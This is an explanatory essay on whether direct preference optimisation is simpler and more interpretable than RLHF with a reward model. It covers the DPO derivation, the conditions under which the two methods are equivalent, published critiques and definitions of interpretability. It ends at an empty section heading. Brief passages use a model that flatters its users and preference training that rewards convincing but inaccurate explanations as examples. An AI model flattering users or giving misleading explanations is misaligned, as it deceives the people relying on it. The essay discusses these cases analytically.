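# Is direct preference optimisation simpler and more interpretable than RLHF with a reward model?

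## What are the two training pipelines, and what is claimed for each?

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model, in which developers adjust the model using judgements about which of two answers is better. By then they have already trained it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The model has learned a great deal from that text, including common misconceptions, but it does not reliably answer users' questions. Developers collect comparisons because helpfulness and good judgement are hard to write down as rules, but people recognise them fairly easily when they see two answers side by side.

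Developers use the comparisons to train a language model in two main ways. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which a group at Stanford University published in May 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO is reputed to be simpler and to produce more interpretable models, though the two claims have different origins. "Interpretable" here roughly means that a person can examine and understand a model's workings or learned preferences.

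### What both pipelines start from

Both pipelines usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model on examples of desired answers. The model being trained is then called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for what is here a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model, and measure how far the policy drifts from it.

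The data are preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In the original recipe, the SFT model generates both answers and a human labeller marks the better one. Anthropic's widely used Helpful and Harmless collection contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two candidate replies, with the one a person preferred marked.

In most popular preference datasets, the labels now come from a strong language model rather than from people, according to *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF. For two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took the chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family.

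### RLHF with a reward model

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that a program could learn to play Atari games from people's choices between pairs of short video clips, without access to the score. OpenAI later applied the method to text summaries, and then to InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT.

The reward model is typically the SFT model over again with a new last layer, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and answer where the original would output a next word. To train it, developers need some link between the numbers and the labellers' choices. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person choosing answer A over answer B is

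P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the network until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all the pairs,

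loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 for a tied pair, 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by three points, and 3.05 when it trails by three.

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt would not change the loss, so a score of 4 means little by itself, and developers often shift the scores to average zero. The formula also assumes that all labellers judge answers on the same scale. Where they disagree, the reward model's scores reflect some compromise between them.

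With the reward model fixed, the developer trains the policy to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over answers the policy generates, of the log of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. If the policy makes an answer ten times as likely as the reference model does, the log is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty reduces that answer's reward by 0.23.

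The reward model was trained on answers like the reference model's, so its scores become unreliable on very different text. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. The penalty also helps keep answers varied, since the policy might otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring reply.

Ordinary gradient training cannot maximise this quantity directly, because generating an answer means picking discrete tokens, and gradients cannot pass from the score back through those picks to the network's weights. RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning, traditionally with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the current policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty. An auxiliary network, the value function, estimates how much reward to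 expect. The program then makes answers whose reward exceeds the estimate more probable and the others less probable, while PPO limits how far the policy can move in one update.

The next round starts with the updated policy, so the model always trains on its own latest answers, which researchers call on-policy data. The reward model replaces labellers in this loop and can score as many new answers as the developer can generate.

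### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the pairs, the SFT model and the reference model and did away with the rest. They showed that the objective above has an exact solution tying the reward to the policy, so that a developer can write the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities and fit it to the pairs. In place of the reward model's score stands the implicit reward of an answer,

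implicit reward = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model),

and the DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with this number put in for r:

loss = −log σ(implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected).

When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on each pair is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of a chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, the gap between the implicit rewards is 0.14 and the loss on that pair falls to 0.63.

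DPO uses ordinary supervised training. The program reads a stored pair of answers, computes the probability of each under both the policy and the reference model, and adjusts the policy's weights. The policy generates no text during training, and no separate network scores the answers. In *Lecture 6* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert describes classic RLHF as "three moving parts": collecting pairs, training a reward model and running reinforcement learning. He says DPO collapses the last two into "one supervised-style loss".

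The developer still has to supply the preference pairs and a sensible reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used an existing SFT model where they could. For dialogue they had none, so they made one by fine-tuning a base model on only the preferred answers.

DPO spread quickly once developers got it working. Zephyr-β used it in October 2023, and Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the later models that used DPO or a variant of it. He now describes it as one of several interchangeable optimisers within a longer process of repeated feedback and training. The choice between the two pipelines is therefore less decisive than it seemed in the debates of 2023.

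### The claims and where they come from

Rafailov and colleagues, who invented DPO, call it "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight" and "substantially simpler to implement and train" than RLHF with PPO. They also report good results "with almost no tuning of hyperparameters", which are settings, such as β or the learning rate, that a developer fixes before training.

"Direct Preference Optimization" argues, partly from theory, that DPO is more stable than PPO. PPO's updates can vary a great deal from batch to batch without a baseline, and the value function that supplies the baseline can be difficult to train. DPO needs no baseline. The paper calls DPO "lightweight" because it trains without sampling and uses fewer networks. The experiments measured output quality, not training time or memory. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat human-written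 summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO.

The comparison with PPO was weaker on dialogue. The DPO paper reports that a publicly available PPO model did not outperform the untuned Pythia-2.8B, the base model for its DPO policy, with any prompt or sampling temperature tried. The paper instead compares DPO with the best of 128 sampled answers, as a rough proxy for PPO. None of its models had more than six billion parameters.

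The claim of "almost no tuning" also needs some qualification. Lambert agrees that direct methods are "far simpler to implement", and he credits DPO with opening preference training to groups that had struggled to reproduce RLHF. But he recalls that practitioners took until about the autumn of 2023 to find the data and settings that made DPO work, especially surprisingly low learning rates.

People mostly claim that the longer pipeline produces better models. PPO trains on fresh answers from the model itself, whereas standard DPO trains on stored answers that earlier or other models wrote. Lambert gives this difference as the main proposed explanation for why direct methods might have a lower maximum quality. If they do, saving effort with DPO can mean accepting a worse model.

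Rafailov and colleagues make no claim about interpretability. The closest they come is a passage offering a "mechanistic understanding of DPO", in which they work out the gradient of the loss to show which way each preference pair pushes the weights, and how hard. This explains the training rule, but not what the trained network has learned or how it arrives at an answer. They use the idea in their subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", to derive and analyse the method. They do not use it to inspect a trained model's preferences, though the subtitle might suggest that those preferences are easy to see.

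The claim that direct methods are more interpretable appears instead in general introductions. One widely read online account of RLHF lists improved interpretability and simpler pipelines among the things that direct methods often bring. It cites no source for this, or for the preceding argument that removing the intermediate reward model makes alignment more transparent. The only references in the passage are attached to the name of the family of methods, and both are to papers about over-optimisation, in which further training against a measure of preference stops improving the answers.

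Removing a separate network is a weak reason to call DPO more interpretable. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns a reward model at its core, a point he thinks people often misunderstand. The learned preferences are now in the policy, and it is far from obvious that they are easier to see there.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They write that DPO "comes with the loss of an explicit, inspectable RM" (reward model), and call this a key tradeoff. Developers usually treat the reward model as a disposable intermediate, but these researchers consider it the most direct and explicit encoding of human values in an AI system, and worth studying for its own sake.

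Christian and colleagues make their remark about DPO in a review of related work, though, and their experiments probe ten open reward models without comparing DPO with PPO. The claim is also narrow, because they accept that DPO captures equivalent preferences from the data and think only that it leaves no separate reward model to inspect.

The popular case for DPO combines two claims that need different evidence. Simplicity concerns the training procedure and can be assessed by counting networks, hours of computing, failed runs and settings to tune, while interpretability concerns what the procedure produces. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on the Reddit summaries, both methods started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and both produced a GPT-J of the same size with changed weights. The brevity of DPO's loss does not make those weights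 easier to interpret. The PPO pipeline also produced a reward model, and whether that is an advantage depends on whether one wants to understand the finished language model or the preferences that shaped it.

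## How does DPO do without a separate reward model?

Rafailov and colleagues use a short derivation to justify replacing the reward model's score with the implicit reward. They start from the objective used in reward-model RLHF and work out which policy would maximise it. They then rearrange the resulting equation to express the reward in terms of the policy.

### The best policy for a given reward

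Take a single prompt. Write π(y) for the probability of an answer y under the policy, π_ref(y) for its probability under the reference model, and r(y) for its reward. Reward-model RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

average of [ r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) ],

where the average runs over answers drawn from the policy. This is the objective from the previous section with the KL penalty written out. Dividing by −β turns it into something to minimise. Since r(y)/β is the log of exp(r(y)/β), the reward can also go inside the logarithm, which leaves

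average of log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution over answers. Its values are positive, but they do not add up to 1. Their sum is called the partition function,

Z = sum over all answers of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution, π*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z. The policy has no effect on Z, so only the KL divergence matters. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. This result is older than DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues cite work on it going back to 2007.

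The formula multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and β is 1. The factor is 2.718 for A and 1 for the others, so the three values become 1.359, 0.3 and 0.2. Their sum, Z, is 1.859, and dividing by it gives the optimal policy's probabilities, about 0.731, 0.161 and 0.108.

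B and C have the same reward, so their probabilities stay in the ratio of three to two. The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.731 and a KL penalty of 0.111, which leaves a total of 0.62. The reference model has no penalty and would score 0.5. A policy that always gave answer A would get the full reward of 1, but its penalty of 0.693 would bring its total below the reference model's. A smaller β reduces the penalty. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy would choose A more than 99.99% of the time.

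With three answers, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10^470 different answers of 100 tokens, and Z is a sum over all of them. Even estimating Z takes a lot of compute. Developers therefore cannot calculate π* directly from a reward model, so they use PPO to approach it by trial and error.

### Turning the policy into a reward

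Taking logs and rearranging the formula for π* gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second contains the intractable sum, but it is the same for every answer to the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Subtracting the reward of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one removes it:

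r(chosen) − r(rejected) = β log(π*(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π*(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)).

A developer can calculate the remaining terms for a given policy by running that policy and the reference model on the two stored responses. Since π* is unknown at the start, DPO puts the trainable policy in its place, which turns the Bradley–Terry loss into the DPO loss given in the previous section.

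In RLHF, the developer fits a reward model and then searches for the policy that scores best under it. DPO fits a reward defined so that its best policy is the network being trained. Rafailov and colleagues call this a change of variables, and they show that the same cancellation works when people rank several answers instead of choosing between two.

In the example with three answers, the implicit reward is log(0.731/0.5) = 0.38 for A and −0.62 for both B and C. The true rewards were 1, 0 and 0, so each implicit reward is lower than the true one by 0.62, which is log Z, and the differences between answers are exactly the same as in the true rewards.

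Comparison data can't recover the missing constant, because two reward functions that differ only by a term that depends on the prompt predict the same choices. Rafailov and colleagues call such rewards equivalent. They also have the same optimal policy, because the extra term multiplies the numerator and denominator of the formula for π* by the same factor. The DPO paper proves that each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one with the form of an implicit reward, the one for which Z equals 1, provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. An implicit reward can therefore express any pattern of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model could.

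An implicit reward can rank answers to the same prompt, but it cannot show that one prompt received better answers than another. Suppose that every answer to one prompt should get a reward of 5 and every answer to another should get −5. Since all the answers to each prompt are equally good, the optimal policy is the same as the reference model for both prompts, and all the implicit rewards are zero. A separate reward model trained only on pairs of answers to the same prompt has no firmer basis for comparing answers across prompts, though it will output numbers that seem to allow this.

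### What a training step does

Training changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For one preference pair, that direction is

β × σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen) × [gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected)].

The gradient of log π(chosen) is the change in the weights that most quickly makes the chosen answer more probable, so the bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor with σ scales this change by the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the rejected answer is the preferred one. That probability is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.05 once the chosen answer leads by three points, and 0.95 if it trails by three. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have almost no further effect. Rafailov and colleagues report that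 a version without this weighting can cause the language model to degenerate.

The reference model appears only in the weighting factor, so it affects the size of each preference pair's gradient but not its direction, which depends on the policy alone.

The loss depends on the gap between the two implicit rewards, which can widen even when both rewards fall. Suppose β is 0.1 and, before training, the log-probability is −40 for the chosen answer and −38 for the rejected one, which are plausible values for answers of a few dozen tokens. After some training, they are −41 and −45. The implicit reward is now 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 for the chosen answer and 0.1 × (−7) = −0.7 for the rejected one. The margin is 0.6, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.44.

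This is good progress by DPO's measure. The rejected answer used to be about seven times as probable as the chosen one, and now the chosen one is about 55 times as probable as the rejected one. But the chosen answer has also lost almost two thirds of its original probability. The DPO loss would have been the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had risen from −40 to −34 and the rejected answer's had not changed. Researchers call a fall in the chosen answer's probability likelihood displacement, and it can be a practical problem in DPO training.

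A chosen answer's probability sometimes should fall. In the example with answers A, B and C, the optimal policy cuts B from 0.3 to 0.161 because A is better. If a labeller compared only B and C and happened to pick B, the chosen answer would still become less probable at the exact optimum of the RLHF objective. But the pair gives no information about where the lost probability should go. In the example it goes to A, the best answer, whereas in a real model it goes to some of the many answers that nobody compared.

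### When the two pipelines share an optimum

The derivation guarantees that DPO and reward-model RLHF have the same best policy only under fairly demanding conditions. People's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the reference model must give every answer some probability. The comparisons must be unlimited and cover the possible answers. The reward model must be able to represent the true reward, and the policy network must be able to represent π*. Both training procedures must find the exact optimum. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the two methods then do equally well on true reward minus the KL penalty.

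In practice, DPO and PPO can produce different results even when their objective is the same. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so they could measure exactly how well each method did. Over 22 runs with various settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. DPO also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's own scores, so a weak reward model, which is how Shi and colleagues explain the result, cannot be the whole explanation. An ideal optimiser with a perfect reward would have done at least as well as DPO, so PPO must have fallen short of the optimum.

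*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the methods are equivalent only if the RLHF-optimal policy also makes the chosen answer more probable than the rejected one in every pair. This can fail when the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer 100 times as probable, people prefer the chosen one 55% of the time (a reward lead of 0.2), and β is 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, so the rejected answer is still about 14 times as probable.

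The warning is useful because the DPO loss can fall while the policy still favours the answer that people like less, but it is less convincing as a difference between the two methods. Given enough comparisons split 55 to 45, DPO fits an implicit reward gap of 0.2, which yields the same policy as RLHF, and the proof by Shi and colleagues does not require any such condition. Yang and colleagues have described when the optimum shared by the two methods is disappointing.

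Hu, Kong and colleagues make a critique with a similar limit in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (ICML 2025). They consider a reference model that is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. They prove, under mild assumptions, that if minimising a DPO-style loss improves the policy on the poor prompts, it must make the policy worse on the ideal ones. Every log ratio is zero at the start of training, and for almost any set of preferences, some move away from zero reduces the loss, however good the reference model was. But π* also differs from the reference model wherever two answers have different rewards, and so would a perfectly optimised PPO policy. The critique therefore applies to the KL-regularised objective as much as to the implicit reward. Hu and colleagues accordingly propose new losses that do not derive from RLHF.

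### Answers that nobody compared

The best-known counterexample to the equivalence comes from Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. It has three possible answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The data contain a single comparison, in which a labeller chose the first answer over the second. If the policy gives these two answers probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

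loss = log(1 + (b/a)^β).

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is not. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore fits the data perfectly, although it nearly always gives an answer that the reference model would never produce and that no labeller has seen. The RLHF optimum π* never gives that answer, because it multiplies the reference probability, which is zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that the policies RLHF could produce are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss.

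The strict version of this conclusion requires the third answer to start with a probability of zero. The equivalence theorem in the DPO paper explicitly requires the reference model to give every answer a positive probability, and ordinary language models do, even if it is tiny. If the third answer starts at 0.02 instead, the lopsided policy still minimises the DPO loss, but it is also the RLHF optimum for some reward model that fits the single comparison equally well and gives the third answer a very high score. The data do not determine that score in either pipeline.

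The two methods still behave differently when the preference data don't cover every possible answer. PPO generates answers from the current policy and applies the KL penalty to them, so a policy that drifts towards an unfamiliar answer soon generates it and is penalised. DPO computes log ratios only for the stored answers, so its policy can drift towards other answers without any direct effect on the loss.

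Xu and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers, using small neural networks as the policy and the reward model. DPO raised the probability of one answer that the data did not cover from 0.11 to 0.23. The separate reward model also overrated some uncovered answers, which shows that training one does not by itself solve the problem of missing comparisons. However, the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting these errors, and PPO learned the right policy. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but such a small example gives little idea of how large the effect is in a language model.

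### Networks that cannot represent the optimum

The derivation allows the policy to be any probability distribution, as if a developer could set the probability of every answer to every prompt independently. In a neural network, changing the weights to favour one answer also changes the probabilities of others, because there are far fewer weights than possible answers. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) examine the consequences in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*.

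In that case DPO may be misspecified, meaning that no setting of the weights gives an implicit reward that matches the true one. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then finds the closest match it can, where closeness depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. A different mix of comparisons can therefore lead to a different policy, even if the true preferences are the same and the data are unlimited.

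Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy starts by giving each a probability of one third, for an average reward of 2. Its only adjustable number is θ, and its probabilities are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so raising the first answer's probability always lowers the second's. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, DPO raises θ to match people's usual preference for the first. With β at 1, the probabilities become about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The second answer, which is the best, is now the least likely, and the average reward has dropped to 1.85.

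RLHF with an accurate reward model would not make this mistake. It evaluates the policy's own average reward, which rises when θ is lowered, so it shifts probability to the second answer. The average reward cannot end below its starting value, because the policy can always stay at the reference model, where the penalty is zero. DPO would also have moved in the right direction if most of the comparisons had been between the first and second answers.

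The proof shows only that the failure can happen, and it uses a policy with one adjustable number, while a real network has billions. Gopalan and colleagues also tried a remedy called AuxDPO on real models. It adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each stored answer, to account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Accuracy rose from 25% before training to 27% with DPO and 39% with AuxDPO. This suggests that standard DPO left a good deal unlearned, but the experiments did not include PPO, so they cannot show how much of the gap to RLHF the correction closed.

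Reward models have limits too, and errors in them carry over to the policy. Shi and colleagues set out the combinations, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO does at least as well, sometimes better |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well, sometimes better | Either may win; they tie if both can express exactly the same rewards |

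Online DPO collects new comparisons of the policy's own answers during training. It does not close the gap with RLHF when only the policy is too limited, but it can beat both RLHF and standard DPO in some cases where the policy and the reward model share the same limitations.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. RLHF outperformed online DPO when they weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers. Online DPO did better when they instead weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. It also did better when both were weak, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two.

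It is harder to say which case is more typical of large models. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has a harder function to learn than the reward model. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy writes one token at a time, so its probability for an early token must reflect how the rest of the answer is likely to turn out. That forecast depends on both the reward and the reference model. This favours a separate reward model when the two models are the same size, but their sizes often differ. InstructGPT had a policy of 175 billion parameters and a reward model of only 6 billion.

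### Learning from a limited number of comparisons

Even when both networks could represent the right solution, they have to learn it from a finite set of pairs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d possible features. A reward model can take advantage of this, and its error after n comparisons shrinks roughly as k log d / n. The error of DPO's implicit reward shrinks no faster than d/n, because the forecast that the policy must encode depends on many features even when the reward depends on few. If ten of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 69. Ignoring constant factors, DPO would then need about 14 times as many comparisons for the same error.

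The size of this advantage depends on an idealised way of fitting the reward model, which searches for the best solution that uses only a few features and is generally slow. For a faster method, Shi and colleagues prove that the error is at most about the square root of k log d / n. Their lower limit on DPO's error applies only when n is roughly d² or more, where the guarantee for the faster method is weaker than d/n. The theory therefore does not establish an advantage for fitting methods that are practical at scale. The experiments with GPT-2-large give some support for one. With between 1,000 and 9,000 training pairs, a separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO did, especially when data were scarce.

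Finite data cause another difficulty when each pair of answers has only one label. The Bradley–Terry model fits that label best if the chosen answer is infinitely better than the other. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, whatever the value of β. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues, who found that implicit rewards can grow towards infinity and that even the chosen answers may end up with almost no probability.

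The loss for a separate reward model has the same flaw, since it is the same formula. However, the developer can stop training the reward model when its accuracy on held-out pairs is highest, as Rafailov and colleagues did in their sentiment experiment, and then use β to set how closely the policy follows its scores. In DPO, a single training run determines both how closely the model fits the preference data and how far the policy moves from the reference model. The developer can stop that run early too, but the distance moved then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β.

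## What would it mean for a preference-trained model to be interpretable?

DPO and reward-model RLHF can start from the same model and the same preference pairs but produce different weights. Whether one set of weights is easier to understand depends on what someone wants to understand about them. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the word, and argued that anyone who makes this claim should first define it.

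Lipton distinguishes transparency, or knowing how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, or drawing useful information from a trained model without necessarily knowing how it works. He describes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation from its inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive explanation. The third kind, algorithmic transparency, applies to the training method. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a single solution, even on new data, but Lipton notes that deep learning offers no such guarantee.

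No large language model is simulatable, because its computation is too long for a person to work through. A model with seven billion parameters needs roughly seven billion multiplications to produce one token, which would take a person about 220 years at one per second. This holds whether the model was trained with DPO or PPO, so DPO can only be more interpretable in some other sense.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable if it can be explained or presented in a way that a person can understand. The most direct test, which they call application-grounded, is whether an explanation helps people do a real job, such as finding a model's errors. A cheaper, human-grounded test uses simplified tasks. People might predict a model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), or say what change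 would produce a different output (counterfactual simulation). Functionally grounded tests involve no people and measure a proxy such as sparsity. They make most sense once experiments with people have validated the proxy. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that researchers in natural language processing rarely run application-grounded tests, because the tests take a long time and apply only to one use.

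### Five things to understand

Calling a preference-trained model interpretable could mean that we can understand how it was trained, what it learned to prefer, how particular training data influenced it, why it gave a particular answer, or how it works internally.

A training procedure is more interpretable if people can better predict its results. One could test this by describing a planned run to engineers, asking what would happen if they halved β or trained for twice as long, and comparing their predictions with the outcome. This is forward simulation applied to training. It requires more than reading the loss function, since an engineer may know DPO's gradient and still not expect the chosen answers to lose probability. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) equates algorithmic transparency with understanding the process and dynamics of training, and treats the lack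 of a unique solution as a reason deep networks are less transparent.

A model's learned standard of preference is what it favours across many prompts. Understanding that standard would be global interpretability in Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms. A person who understood it could state it, including its flaws, and predict which of two new answers the model would favour. The test pairs should distinguish between standards that usually favour the same answer, for instance by setting a long, wrong answer against a short, correct one. Lipton illustrates why this matters with a medical model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A language model could similarly learn to favour length if labellers tended to choose longer answers. In reward-model RLHF, an investigator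 also has to specify whether they mean the reward model's standard or the policy's, since the two can differ.

One can measure the influence of a preference pair by comparing the trained model with the model that the same procedure would have produced without that pair. In this sense, a pipeline is more interpretable if an investigator can predict more accurately how removing some of the data would change the model. Checking these predictions requires retraining, which takes a lot of compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys estimates of influence based on retraining and others based on gradients, which take less compute.

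In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) analyse a simplified version of training in which the network's outputs change linearly with its weights. They argue that DPO's update then comes from relatively few preference pairs. The pairs that are hardest to separate dominate because DPO's gradient gives them more weight. Their experiments, on models of up to nine billion parameters, support this. An investigator might therefore have fewer pairs to read, although a small share of a large dataset can still be thousands of pairs. A similar argument may apply to a separate reward model, which has the same logistic loss, but its training pairs affect the policy only indirectly, through the scores it gives to newly sampled answers.

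Local interpretability concerns the reason for a particular answer. If a model refuses a request, a good explanation would let the user say which change to the prompt would have got a different response. Counterfactual simulation measures this directly. The model can write an explanation itself, but Lipton warns that plausible explanations can mislead, especially when developers optimise them to satisfy people. This warning applies to both DPO and RLHF, because if labellers choose explanations that sound convincing, preference training will make explanations more convincing whether or not they are accurate.

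Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's internal computation. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compare it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers look for features, the recognisable properties a network encodes, and circuits, the pathways that connect features to behaviour. For example, the word "dog" might activate features for "animal" and "has four legs". One known circuit continues repeated text. If "Mr Dursley" has already appeared, the circuit uses that occurrence to complete the name after a later "Mr D".

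A model's computation is more interpretable if researchers can, with the same effort, explain more of its behaviour and better predict what happens when they alter its parts. If they already understand some circuits in the SFT model and those circuits survive preference training, they have less new work to do. A training method that hardly changed the model would therefore score well on this measure, even if the changes it did make were hard to understand.

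### From simpler training to a more interpretable model

The popular argument for DPO treats simplicity in training as a reason to expect interpretability in the model. Its steps are roughly these:

1. DPO has fewer stages and networks than reward-model RLHF.
2. People can understand a training procedure more easily when it has fewer parts.
3. People who better understand a model's training also better understand the resulting model.
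4. DPO-trained models are therefore more interpretable than models trained by reward-model RLHF.

The first premise is true, and the second is reasonable as a claim about the mechanics. An engineer can read a DPO training program much faster than a PPO one. But both programs use gradients to train a deep network, and neither has algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense.

The third premise is the weak one. Barez and colleagues write of neural networks that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Next-word prediction is simpler than DPO, since it needs no reference model or preference labels. If simple training made models interpretable, pre-trained networks would be easy to understand, and there would be little need for mechanistic interpretability. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as algorithmically transparent too, but an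 algorithmically transparent model need not be simulatable, because a person can understand a training method without being able to follow the model it produces.

More complicated training can make a model easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers fine-tune a language model together with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, and force the features' directions to be perpendicular. This complicates the training, but it gives each activation a unique description in terms of features, which researchers can recover reliably.

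Suppose a DPO run and a PPO run finished with identical weights. The two models would give every answer with the same probability, and any examination of their internals would have the same result, so neither could be more interpretable than the other. They would also have the same implicit reward for every answer, given the same reference model and β, because the formula for that reward uses only those two inputs and the policy. A developer can therefore calculate it for a PPO-trained model too.

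The two runs would differ only in their by-products and history. The PPO run would have produced a reward model, and perhaps a record of sampled answers and their scores, which would give the developer more to examine, though the reward model's preferences might not match the policy's. If the developer removed one preference pair and repeated both runs, the two new models might no longer be identical, and the effect of that pair might be easier to predict in one pipeline than in the other.

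The finished models can differ in interpretability only if the two pipelines produce different weights. In practice they almost certainly will, since they share an optimum only under demanding conditions. But researchers have to examine the networks to find out which weights are easier to understand, because the number of stages in each pipeline doesn't indicate this.

A better argument for DPO is that it has fewer stages in which the cause of a behaviour can lie. Suppose a model flatters its users. After RLHF with a reward model, the cause could be in the preference pairs, or the reward model could have generalised badly from good pairs. PPO could also have exploited a small error in the scores, or the KL penalty could have been too weak. After DPO, there is no separate reward model or sampling loop to check. This is an advantage for someone trying to fix a training run, and it concerns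 the procedure and the influence of the data.

The advantage has limits. Both pipelines share pre-training and SFT, so the flattery may have begun in those stages. A separate reward model also gives the investigator an intermediate result to check. If it scores flattering answers highly, the fault lies in the reward model or its data. If it doesn't, the investigator should look at the reinforcement learning. DPO merges these steps, so there are fewer possible causes but also fewer ways to tell them apart. Its policy can also drift towards answers that appear in no preference pair, in which case reading the data may not reveal the cause.

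One could test the reply with an application-grounded evaluation, by planting a known fault in a set of preference pairs, training a model by each method, and timing how long investigators took to find the fault. If the investigators working with DPO found it sooner, that would be good evidence that DPO is easier to debug, but it would not show that the network's computation was any clearer.

### Reading information from activations

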